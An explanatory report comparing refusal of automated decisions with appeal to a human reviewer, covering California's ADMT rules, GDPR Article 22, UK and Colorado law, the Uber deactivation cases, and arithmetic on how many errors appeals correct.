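# Can human review after the fact substitute for refusing automated decisions?

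## What is the choice between refusing an automated decision and appealing it?

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Lenders use such systems to reject loan applications, employers to screen CVs, and public agencies to flag benefit claims as fraudulent. Lawmakers can protect people from bad automated decisions in two main ways. The first is refusal, where a human decides without the system, either because the person opts out or because a rule forbids automation. The second is appeal, where the system decides and the person can then ask for a review by a human who has the power to change the decision.

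A legal system can offer both refusal and appeal, but sometimes an appeal replaces the right to refuse. California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) excuse a business from offering an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Whether people lose anything as a result depends on which mistakes the system makes and who can notice them.

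### One loan application, three arrangements

Suppose Dana, a courier, can't work until she replaces her broken van, so she applies to an online lender for $6,000. The lender's software scores every application and would reject hers.

To refuse the automated decision, Dana tells the lender in advance that she wants a person to decide. A loan officer reads her file, perhaps phones her, and approves or rejects the loan without using the software. Dana has to choose without knowing whether the software would have approved her in seconds, and the officer may take a week and still get it wrong.

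Refusal need not depend on Dana, because a rule can ban automation for everyone. Such a ban is easily confused with an opt-out. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right "not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, read this as a broad opt-out. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, that the article is a prohibition in principle, with exceptions, and can be breached even if the individual never invokes the right. The difference matters for people who never learn that a machine judged them, because they would not know to use an opt-out.

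In the override arrangement, the software only recommends that the lender turn Dana down. A loan officer then either accepts the recommendation or overrides it before the decision takes effect. An override is upward if the officer rates the applicant as riskier than the software did, and downward if the officer rates them as less risky. Dana doesn't have to do anything, and no harm begins until the officer signs off.

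In public agencies, officials usually see the system's assessment and then validate or modify it, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). They may therefore never form a judgment of their own. To test whether the order matters, the researchers asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness testimony, with help from a fictitious AI system that was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Some participants gave their own judgment before seeing the AI assessment and some after. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when the assessment came first. The participants in the first experiment were laypeople working online, so the effect could be quite different in size among loan officers or judges.

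With an appeal, the software turns Dana down and nobody at the lender reads her file unless she objects. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) argue for this design in *How AI can learn from the law*, mainly with medical examples. It saves reviewers' time because only some cases reach them, and it brings in facts that the software had no field for. They imagine an algorithm that ranks patients for a kidney transplant partly by their distance from the donor. Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a human reviewer might decide a patient there deserves a different answer. They also point out that adding a human at the first stage can make decisions worse, since human judges are less consistent than algorithms.

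But the burden is now on Dana to suspect a mistake, find out how to complain and put a case together, and she has no van in the meantime. Her reviewer also starts from a finished decision and may give it a great deal of weight, because of instructions or habit.

All of these arrangements involve a human at some point, and people also design and train the software. Huq concludes that a claimed right to a human decision is really about when a human gets involved.

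### The mistakes nobody complains about

If the software wrongly approves another applicant who later defaults, that applicant has no reason to appeal the approval. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* makes the same point about exam grades. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams and estimated students' grades, partly by statistical analysis of past results. If students can appeal individually, those whose grades are too low will do so, but those whose grades are too high will not. Richer families will probably appeal more often, so the corrections may go disproportionately to them, and some may go to students whose low grades were right.

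An official in the override arrangement at least sees every application, including those the software recommends approving, and so can in principle catch wrongful approvals as well as wrongful denials.

Mistakes against people also stay hidden when they don't appeal. In the United Kingdom, tribunals overturned 3% of initial decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026). This low figure could mean that officials seldom err, but it could equally mean that many people with a good case gave up or won at an earlier stage. Human officials make these decisions, but the figure would be just as hard to interpret if a machine made them.

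### Three ways a decision can be wrong

The simplest error is a wrong fact, as when the software might count a debt that Dana has already repaid. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) lists other examples from lending, such as duplicate entries in a credit history or a court record that belongs to somebody with the same name. Dana can prove an error like this with a single document, provided she knows what the lender has on file.

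A system can also have the facts right but misapply the lender's own policy. The policy might say to average a courier's income over twelve months, while the software uses only the last month. A reviewer can catch this by redoing the calculation, but Dana may be unable to tell from the outside whether the system misapplied a rule or used a wrong fact. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank rejects because her ratio of debt to income looks too high. The cause could be a clerical error, old data or a wrong formula. They recommend that the bank show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct. They also distinguish the evidence that should trigger a review from the stronger evidence that should overturn the decision. This distinction is useful because an applicant who can't see inside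 the system can often provide only the first kind.

The hardest error to deal with is a prediction that does not come true. The lender can't observe whether an applicant will repay, so it estimates the probability from the facts it has and turns down anyone below some threshold. Even if every fact about Dana is correct and the software follows the policy exactly, the lender may turn her down when she would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues give the extreme case of an applicant who looks hopeless on all the evidence and later wins the lottery, which no reviewer could have foreseen.

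Most failed predictions are less hopeless than that, because there is often evidence the system never considered. Dana, for example, may have just signed a one-year contract with a delivery firm. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence never raises the expected number of wrong decisions made by an ideal decision maker, who draws the best possible conclusion from whatever evidence is available. Real reviewers aren't ideal, so the theorem is a stronger reason to let Dana submit her contract than to trust what the reviewer does with it.

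They also suggest a check that needs no new evidence about Dana. A developer can usually build many models that perform about equally well on the same data but disagree about individuals. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would refuse Dana and 30 would approve her. Then either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong about her, depending on which decision her facts justify. So a lender that picked one of these models more or less arbitrarily ran at least a 30% risk of making a decision the evidence doesn't justify.

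A reviewer who upholds a mistaken prediction may also never learn of the mistake. Once the lender turns Dana down, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the same problem in court, where nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

### Counting mistakes in a risk tool

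A risk tool is a scoring system that estimates the chance of an event, such as a default, a rearrest or a missed court date. It can make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive treats someone as a risk, or as ineligible, when they are not, and a false negative does the reverse.

Suppose that of 100 applicants, 20 would default and 80 would repay. The tool marks 30 as high risk and the lender turns them down. Of those, 12 would have defaulted and 18 would have repaid, so the 18 are false positives. The lender approves the other 8 future defaulters, who are false negatives. If the lender instead turns down only the 15 riskiest applicants, it might refuse 8 future defaulters and 7 people who would have repaid. False positives would fall from 18 to 7, and false negatives would rise from 8 to 12. To set the threshold, the lender has to decide which mistake is worse, and it can't settle that question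 by collecting more data.

Figures like these are easy to misquote. The 18 false positives are 22.5% of the applicants who would have repaid, but 60% of those the lender turned down. Reports often give only the second kind of number. Michigan's MiDAS system tagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and roughly 85% of those tags were false, according to Psyche. When humans worked with the system in the same period, about 44% of their fraud findings were false. That rate is much better but still dreadful, and part of the difference could come from the humans handling different claims.

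Overall accuracy can also mislead. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time but useless. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who reoffends as higher risk than a random person who does not. If two people reoffend and five don't, there are ten ways to pair someone who does with someone who doesn't. A tool that ranks the reoffender higher in seven of those pairs has an AUC of 0.7. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that courts use before trial, so a reviewer would have many errors to correct, if they could tell which cases the tool got wrong.

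### What "substitute" could mean

One way to compare appeal with refusal is to count wrong decisions. By this standard, an appeal is as good as refusal if automated decisions plus appeals leave no more mistakes uncorrected than human decisions would. Huq's position fits this standard. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) summarizes it as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. By this standard, refusal has no special priority, and refusing does harm where the software makes fewer mistakes than the loan officer.

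Another standard is the harm people suffer before the mistake is corrected. Say a human decision takes 5 working days and an appeal takes 22. If a ban on automation makes all 100 applicants wait for a human, they wait a total of 500 days. If the software decides at once, and all 18 wrongly refused applicants appeal and win, they wait a total of 396. The total is lower, but only the people the software misjudged have to wait, and Dana's business, which could have survived a 5-day wait, might fail during a 22-day one.

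The last standard is equal respect for a person's wish to be judged by a human. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. Someone who agrees could object to a machine's verdict even when it is correct. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues instead that people accept a decision when they can question it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation that makes sense to them. A good appeal can meet this standard if respect requires a hearing by a human with real power, but not if it requires that no machine judge the person in the first place.

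### Why evidence on overrides is only an analogy

Most of the criminal justice evidence on humans correcting risk tools concerns overrides, in which a probation officer or judge saw a recommendation and could depart from it before anyone acted on it. Appeals differ from overrides in ways that have opposing effects.

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals work because losing parties often know that something went wrong, and their complaints direct the reviewer to the cases worth reopening. A probation officer deciding which automated scores to override has no such complaints to go on. Nobody brings new evidence of the tool's mistakes either, although a judge may well notice things the tool can't, such as a defendant's remorse. For both reasons, a poor record of overrides could understate what appeals can do.

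British disability tribunals give some idea of how much new evidence matters. According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2024), the main recorded reason for overturning a decision in the first nine months of 2023 was a different conclusion on substantially the same facts in 56% of cases, convincing oral evidence in 37%, and new documents in only 1%. So hearing from the claimant helps a lot, but in more than half of these cases a second look was enough.

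A reviewer on appeal may hesitate to reverse a finished decision, because doing so means declaring that the institution was wrong. An officer who overrides a recommendation is making the first decision and has nothing to undo. Good overrides could therefore lead people to overestimate how well appeals work.

The rates aren't comparable either. An override rate is the share of all recommendations that humans depart from, while an overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change. If 100 people are refused, 10 appeal and 5 win, the overturn rate is 50%. If an official instead overrides 5 of 100 recommended refusals, the override rate is 5%, even though the same number of outcomes change. A direct comparison of the two designs would be much better than an analogy, but Cohen and colleagues found little evidence of that kind when they looked in 2023.

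## Where does the law accept an appeal in place of refusal?

California lets a business offer an appeal instead of the right to opt out of some automated decisions. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), people can by default opt out when a business uses automated decision-making technology to make a "significant decision", meaning one that gives or denies them a loan, housing, education, work or healthcare. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but a business that already uses the technology has until January 1, 2027, to comply.

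If these rules cover Dana's lender, the lender decides whether to let her opt out or let her appeal. The rules apply only to businesses, so they give neither option to a person whose benefit claim a state agency rejects.

### What California demands of an appeal

To use the exception, the lender must designate a reviewer who knows how to "interpret and use the output" of the ADMT and has "the authority to change the decision based on their analysis". The reviewer must "review and analyze" that output and any other information relevant to changing the decision. They must consider what Dana provides and may also look at other sources. The lender must also explain how to appeal, let Dana submit evidence, and keep the process easy, with "minimal steps".

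So Dana could show her new delivery contract to someone with real power, which is a substantial benefit. But the conditions leave out several things a lawyer would expect of a court appeal. The reviewer doesn't have to be independent of the team that runs the software, decide the case afresh, or give reasons. The business also doesn't have to suspend the decision while the appeal is pending. Suspension matters far more to someone who has just lost a job than to someone who never had the loan.

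The business has 10 business days to confirm that it received the appeal and 45 calendar days to answer it, and it can take another 45 if it explains why. Dana could therefore wait 90 days for a ruling on a van she needs now. The same time limits apply if she first asks how the software reached its result, so the two steps together could take 180 days.

An opt-out works faster in one respect. If Dana opts out before the lender starts processing her data with the software, the lender must not start. If she opts out later, it has to stop within 15 business days. But the regulations set no deadline for the human decision that follows, so she could still lose the business if the loan officer is slow.

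Opting out is also easier than appealing. The lender can't require Dana to verify her identity before she opts out, beyond what it needs to find her file. For an appeal, it must verify her identity, and it can deny the appeal if it hasn't done so within 45 days. This rule sensibly prevents strangers from reopening someone else's loan application, but it adds another point at which people with a good case may drop out.

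An employer or college doesn't have to offer applicants an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess how well they would perform, and if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software that allocates work or sets pay. Neither exception covers promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal, so a worker dismissed by software, for example, can still opt out or appeal.

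### How the drafts described the reviewer

CPPA listed the appeal exception in a fact sheet on an earlier draft, but later changed what it required of the reviewer. CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) required somebody "qualified" to understand the decision and "the consequences of the decision for the consumer". The final text replaces the requirement to understand the consequences with one to understand the software's output.

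A loan officer who has dealt with couriers for twenty years but doesn't know how the score works would probably have met the draft standard and might fail the final one. An analyst who can read the score but has never considered why a courier needs a van could pass the final one. In other ways the final text is stricter, since the draft required the reviewer to consider what the applicant sent in but not to examine the software's output or other relevant evidence. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency cut the word "qualified" because the new text spells out the qualifications, and that it wanted to keep businesses without adequate human review from using the exception. The change probably helps reviewers catch misapplied rules, but it does less for people who received a needlessly harsh decision.

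The agency also deleted an exception for security and fraud prevention, which it had meant only for certain kinds of profiling that the final rules no longer cover. A lender can still reject an individual opt-out request if it has documented, good-faith grounds to believe the request is fraudulent, but it can't deny everyone the opt-out merely by saying that its software prevents fraud.

### The way out of the California rules

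A change to the definition of ADMT matters more than any of this. The 2024 draft covered software whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, such as a score that a loan officer relied on heavily. The final text covers software only if it replaces human decision-making, or if the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. A human counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

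The rules require nearly the same things of a reviewer on appeal. If a loan officer meets these requirements before the lender turns Dana down, the lender does not have to offer her an opt-out or an appeal. In effect, a California business can let people opt out, let them appeal, or put a human in the override arrangement so that the rules no longer apply.

Business groups had asked for something close to this. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the draft created opt-out rights that the statute didn't contain, and it wanted the opt-out limited to significant decisions made without human involvement (CalChamber, 2025). Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America, said the CPPA clearly had the authority to regulate these systems (EPIC and CFA, 2025). The CPPA narrowed the rules anyway, and it attributes this partly to comments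 asking it to bring them closer to other jurisdictions' laws.

Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, objected that a thin layer of human oversight would now exempt influential software from the rules. They argued that people tend to defer to automated systems, even ones they suspect of malfunctioning, and that companies have an incentive to hurry their reviewers. Their best example comes from health insurance, where many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The news organization ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors could reject claims without opening the patient's file, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica later reported that Cigna tracked its doctors' productivity on a dashboard and warned at least one that she would lose her job if she didn't speed up.

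Nobody can analyze a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so a California business that reviewed decisions that quickly would presumably fail the test for human involvement. But the regulations set no minimum time for a review, and a rejected applicant cannot see how long one took. Cigna's doctors also acted before the rejection took effect, so the example undermines confidence in prior review at least as much as in appeals.

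Gedye and colleagues also worried about hiring software that advises a manager but leaves the decision to them. Journalists found that one product, Retorio, changed its assessment of an applicant who put on glasses or a headscarf, or sat in front of a bookshelf. Another, Curious Thing, gave high marks for English to somebody who answered entirely in German. If a manager does enough to count as involved, the employer doesn't have to tell applicants that it uses such a product.

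A smaller complaint is about when businesses must tell people their rights. An earlier draft required businesses to remind people, after an adverse decision, that they could ask how the software had worked, but the agency cut that requirement. The lender still has to tell Dana about her right to appeal, but it can do so when it collects her data. By the time it rejects her, she may well have forgotten the notice or never have read it.

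The board kept the narrower version. The final text was largely the one it had put out for comment in May 2025, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. Board member Alastair Mactaggart said the board could "always come back and reevaluate it" if something proved unworkable.

### How Article 22 of the GDPR works

In the European Union, by contrast, offering an appeal doesn't by itself entitle a business to automate a decision. If Dana lived in Rotterdam, a lawyer would apply Article 22 of the GDPR step by step.

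1. **Is there a decision with legal or similarly significant effects?** The GDPR's own preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Dana passes easily.
2. **Is the decision based "solely" on automated processing?** If a human plays a meaningful part, Article 22 doesn't apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does.
3. **Does an exception apply?** There are three. The decision may be necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law may authorize it, or the person may have given explicit consent.
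4. **Are the safeguards in place?** Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorizes the automation, that law has to provide suitable safeguards of its own.

Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records.

The Dutch lender would therefore have to establish an exception first and then offer human intervention as well, whereas the Californian lender is allowed to automate if it offers an appeal. The difference may be smaller in practice, because an online lender will usually argue that it needs automation to enter into the contract. If that argument succeeds, Dana's main protection in Rotterdam is also an appeal.

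The strength of the appeal then depends on what the human has to do. The United Kingdom kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU. Under that version, residents had a month to contest a decision and ask for a "fresh decision that is not based solely on automated processing", according to *Data protection and your rights*, a notice from St Helens Council, an English local authority. This is closer to a fresh review than anything in the California conditions. But the new decision can still be based largely on automation, so the second decision-maker could give the same score a lot of weight.

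The contract exception also depends on what counts as "necessary". If a lender could employ people to read applications, automation may be convenient but not necessary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would let a business rely on the exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The ban would remain, but it would restrict automated decisions about loans and other contracts much less, and people would mostly have to rely on asking for a human afterward.

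### When a credit score is already the decision

The second step, whether a decision is "solely" automated, has caused the most trouble. *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI and Shoosmiths' advice for London's local authorities, points out that the GDPR's preamble uses the phrase "without any human intervention", but adds that a preamble is only a guide to interpretation. Taken literally, the phrase would let a lender escape Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". European data protection regulators have rejected that reading in their guidelines. They expect oversight to be more than a token gesture and to come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision.

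*OQ v Land Hessen*, the 2023 judgment that treated Article 22 as a prohibition, also dealt with a subtler way to avoid that prohibition. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay and sells this score to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score. When OQ asked for information about the score, SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

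The EU's Court of Justice disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would have had no duty under Article 22. (A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerns how much explanation people in this position can demand.)

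If a loan officer nearly always follows the credit agency's score, the agency may have made the automated decision before the officer opened Dana's file, even though the officer signed it. The Court gave no figure for how often a lender must depart from a score to avoid this result. A lender that approved one in a thousand low-scoring applicants would surely have difficulty avoiding it, but the answer is less clear for a lender that approved one in ten.

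California's abandoned "key factor" test resembled the European approach because it also depended on how much weight the software's output carried. California's final test depends instead on what the human reviewer knows, examines and has the power to change. Both approaches can fail. If a conscientious officer agrees with a very accurate score nearly every time, a European court might wrongly infer that the score decided everything. An officer in California may have the necessary training and authority and still approve whatever appears on the screen.

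### Uber's deactivated drivers

Dutch courts and regulators have applied these ideas to people who lost their livelihoods. Uber's European head office is in Amsterdam, so drivers from other countries have brought complaints to the Netherlands.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court largely sided with Uber in a case about drivers it had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. The court accepted that employees had investigated before Uber permanently deactivated the accounts. Software had imposed some temporary blocks by itself, but the court didn't consider their effects lasting enough for Article 22 to apply.

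The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was much more skeptical in April 2023. It held that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in dismissing drivers was much more than symbolic, even though Uber had staff who handled such cases. The ruling in effect requires the company to prove what its reviewers did. The company should bear that burden, since a driver can't know what happened in an office in another country.

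The Dutch Data Protection Authority then went further, fining Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated August 17, 2026. The case began in 2020, when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that Uber had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, and had deactivated them temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority counted these as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention" in making them.

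According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Uber's conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022, and drivers earned nothing from the platform while their accounts were blocked. The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the process. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine.

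In the decision imposing the fine, the authority found no human involvement at all, so it didn't have to decide whether a hurried or badly trained reviewer would have satisfied Article 22. The 2023 judgment is a better guide to how much human involvement is enough, because in that case Uber pointed to actual employees and the court found their role insufficient.

Uber told Reuters that it would appeal the fine, and that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute decisions. If the authority is right that no human took part when Uber deactivated the accounts, a dispute process afterward can't by itself make those decisions lawful, and Uber would still need one of the three exceptions.

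The authority also counted temporary deactivations as significant, which the District Court had declined to do in 2021. CNIL explains that a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money. A successful appeal restores the account but not the income the driver lost while it was blocked. If harm that a company can later reverse is still serious enough to trigger the ban, the chance of reversal is a weak argument for letting software act first.

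The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle data, reaches a similar conclusion about timing. Humans can oversee a system at several stages, but EDPS (2025) considers oversight during live operation potentially the most consequential, because a human can still step in before the output takes effect. This supports reviewing decisions beforehand rather than on appeal, provided that the human reviews them properly.

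### The United Kingdom drops the general ban

The United Kingdom moved in the other direction on February 5, 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These permit most automated decisions that significantly affect people, as long as the organization provides safeguards. A British lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract, or obtain explicit consent, before using software to turn Dana down. It still needs a legal basis for using her data, as it would for any other processing.

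The new Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and makes the extent of profiling relevant to whether there was such involvement. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Article 22C contains the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers make further regulations, including on what counts as meaningful involvement.

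The safeguards combine notice with a right of appeal. The organization must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations, let them obtain human intervention, and let them contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* adds that organizations must apply these safeguards consistently. They must also give each person information about all the automated decisions they make about that person. This duty could make the right to contest more useful, because someone who hears about a decision only because it went badly can't easily tell whether something unusual happened.

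British guidance expects more of reviewers than California does in at least one respect. The ICO's *Human review* looks for "appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence", while California's conditions include versions of knowledge and authority but don't mention independence. A reviewer whose manager built the scoring system, or whose bonus depends on processing cases quickly, could meet California's conditions and still be reluctant to say the system was wrong. But the British wording is guidance, not statute, so its effect depends on whether the regulator enforces it.

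The United Kingdom has arguably accepted appeal in place of refusal more fully than California has. A Californian business must offer an opt-out if it doesn't run an appeals process, while a British organization only has to offer one where the sensitive-data restrictions require explicit consent. But the British safeguards cover public bodies as well as businesses, and have no general exemption for hiring software.

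### Colorado's two approaches and a Californian bill on dismissals

Colorado has used both refusal and appeal, in separate statutes. The Colorado Privacy Act of 2021 lets people opt out of profiling that feeds into significant decisions. Under the state attorney general's rules for that act, this right depends on how much a human contributes to the decision. A business must honor the opt-out if the processing is fully automated or if a human merely looks over the result. It can deny the opt-out if a human meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change or influence the outcome. Other laws tend not to distinguish clearly between these two human roles.

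In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law on artificial intelligence, SB 24-205, that required businesses to let people correct wrong data and appeal an adverse decision, with human review "if technically feasible". A business could withhold the appeal when it wasn't in the person's best interest, for example if delay might endanger their life. It is hard to think of a decision about a loan or a job that no human could technically review, but the feasibility condition would still have let businesses argue that review wasn't feasible. After objections from industry, legislators postponed the law's start from February 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026, so its text is better evidence of how lawmakers can design an appeal than of how an appeal works in practice.

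California's Senate Bill 947 calls for human corroboration before certain dismissals and disciplinary actions that rely on automated systems. Under the privacy regulations, an employer could let software fire somebody first and then hear an appeal within 90 days. With corroboration, a human has to find support for the decision before the worker loses any pay. How much this helps depends on what counts as support. If a manager can corroborate a low productivity score by checking that the software did produce it, the worker gains very little. The requirement comes much closer to a real second decision if the manager has to look for separate evidence, such as customer complaints or the worker's own account.

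The table gives the main protection under each law. "Prior review" means that a human has to take part before the decision takes effect.

| Law | Main protection | How the other protections come in |
|---|---|---|
| California ADMT regulations | Refusal or appeal, as the business chooses | Adequate prior review takes a decision outside the rules. Some hiring, admission, work allocation and pay decisions need neither an opt-out nor an appeal. |
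| California SB 947 | Prior review | Covers certain dismissals and disciplinary actions. |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Refusal, through a general ban | Meaningful prior review takes a decision outside the ban. Appeal is a safeguard under the contract and consent exceptions. |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Appeal | Tight restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. |
| Colorado Privacy Act | Refusal, through an opt-out | A business can deny the opt-out if a human is meaningfully involved beforehand. |
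| Colorado SB 24-205, as passed in 2024 | Appeal | Human review only "if technically feasible". |

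## How many wrong decisions does an appeal put right?

Appeals can correct a wrong decision only if the person affected files one and the reviewer finds in their favor. If one wronged person in ten appeals, and reviewers side with eight in ten of those who do, appeals correct 8% of the mistakes made against people. Even if reviewers caught every mistake in the cases they saw, appeals would correct only 10%.

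### The arithmetic of appeals

Five quantities determine how many mistakes remain after appeals:

- *e* is the share of all decisions that are wrong against the person
- *a* is the share of wronged people who appeal
- *s* is the share of their appeals that succeed
- *b* is the share of correctly treated people who appeal
- *f* is the share of those appeals that succeed

The share of wronged people who both appeal and win is *a* times *s*, or *as*. This is the correction share. The rest of the original errors, *e*(1 − *as*), survive because the person lost or never appealed. Reviewers also create some errors of their own. Of the correctly treated people, who make up 1 − *e* of the total, a share *b* appeals and a share *f* of those appeals succeeds when it shouldn't. So the share of decisions that are wrong after all the appeals is:

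*e*(1 − *as*) + (1 − *e*)*bf*

Suppose a lender's software decides 100,000 loan applications, and 10% of the decisions wrongly go against the applicant. Of those 10,000 applicants, 10% appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, so appeals fix 800 errors. Of the 90,000 applicants who got correct decisions, 1% appeal. Reviewers wrongly side with 10% of those 900 people, which adds 90 errors. That leaves 10,000 − 800 + 90 = 9,290 errors.

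Reviewers changed 890 of the 1,900 decisions they examined, or about 47%. The lender could truthfully advertise that nearly half of all appeals succeed, even though 92% of the people it wronged never had their decisions corrected. Whether 9,290 errors is too many depends on how many humans would have made without the software.

The 1% figure is a share of all correctly treated people, most of whom got their loan and have nothing to appeal. If the lender rightly refused 20,000 people, the 900 appeals come from 4.5% of them.

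The correction share is the share of wronged people who appeal multiplied by the share of their appeals that succeed, so it can never exceed the share who appeal. In this example, perfect reviewers would fix 200 more errors, while doubling the number of wronged people who appeal would fix 800 more, if their cases were as easy to prove. With its current reviewers, the lender would need 62.5% of the people it wronged to appeal in order to correct half of its mistakes.

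If the software rarely makes mistakes, appeals can increase the number of errors. If only 1% of decisions are wrong and the other rates stay the same, reviewers fix 80 of 1,000 errors but add 99, so the total rises to 1,019. The new errors all favor applicants, though, and a legislature might well accept 99 undeserved loans to correct 80 wrongful refusals.

The formula also leaves out decisions that wrongly favored people, since those people don't appeal. If the software made another 5,000 such mistakes, appeals would correct none of them.

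### Why a high overturn rate is hard to interpret

An institution can easily work out its overturn rate, because it knows how many appeals it received and how many decisions it changed. It usually doesn't know how many people it wronged, so it can't calculate the correction share. The overturn rate is a poor substitute, as the table shows with versions of the lender example that each change one thing.

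| Change to the example | Overturn rate | Correction share | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 8% | 9,290 |
| Reviewers accept only 40% of good appeals | 26% | 4% | 9,690 |
| Reviewers never make a mistake | 53% | 10% | 9,000 |
| The software wrongs 30% of people | 67% | 8% | 27,670 |
| Only 0.2% of correctly treated people appeal | 69% | 8% | 9,218 |

Better review and less accurate software both raise the overturn rate. Tripling the software's errors raises it by 20 percentage points, while making the reviewers perfect raises it by 6.

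In the last row, the reviewers and the software are exactly as good as before, but people with weak cases don't appeal, perhaps because a lawyer has told them they would lose. An appeal fee or a long form could also deter them, but it would probably deter some people with good cases too. The overturn rate could then rise while the number of corrected mistakes fell.

### Medicare Advantage: high overturn rate, few appeals

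Medicare Advantage provides a real, large-scale example. Its private health insurance plans cover people in Medicare, the US federal program for older and disabled Americans. The insurer often has to approve a treatment before the patient gets it, a requirement called prior authorization.

Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of those denials, but insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. Together, these rates imply that appeals changed about 9% of all denials, or roughly 380,000, while the other 3.7 million stood.

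KFF mentions that insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests, but these figures don't separate automated denials from those made by a doctor or nurse. The overturn rate for automated denials could be higher or lower than 80.7%.

The share of mistakes that these appeals corrected depends on how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong. For simplicity, the following figures assume that insurers decided every appeal correctly. If 10% of the unappealed denials were wrong, appeals corrected about half of all the mistakes. If 40% were wrong, appeals corrected about 21%. If the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, appeals corrected 11.5%.

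The middle of that range seems more plausible than either end. Doctors probably appeal most often for the patients with the clearest need, so the appealed denials should be wrong more often than average. But appeals take time, and some people with strong cases will be too ill or too busy to pursue them.

An overturned denial doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. The insurer could then have been right on the evidence it had, but the patient still had to wait for treatment they needed.

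The figures vary widely between insurers. At Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, 1.6% of denials led to an appeal, and 51.0% of appeals succeeded. Centene, which had the second-highest denial rate of the large insurers, overturned 95.5% of the denials that people appealed. Perhaps its reviewers are generous, or it denies too many requests it should have approved at the start.

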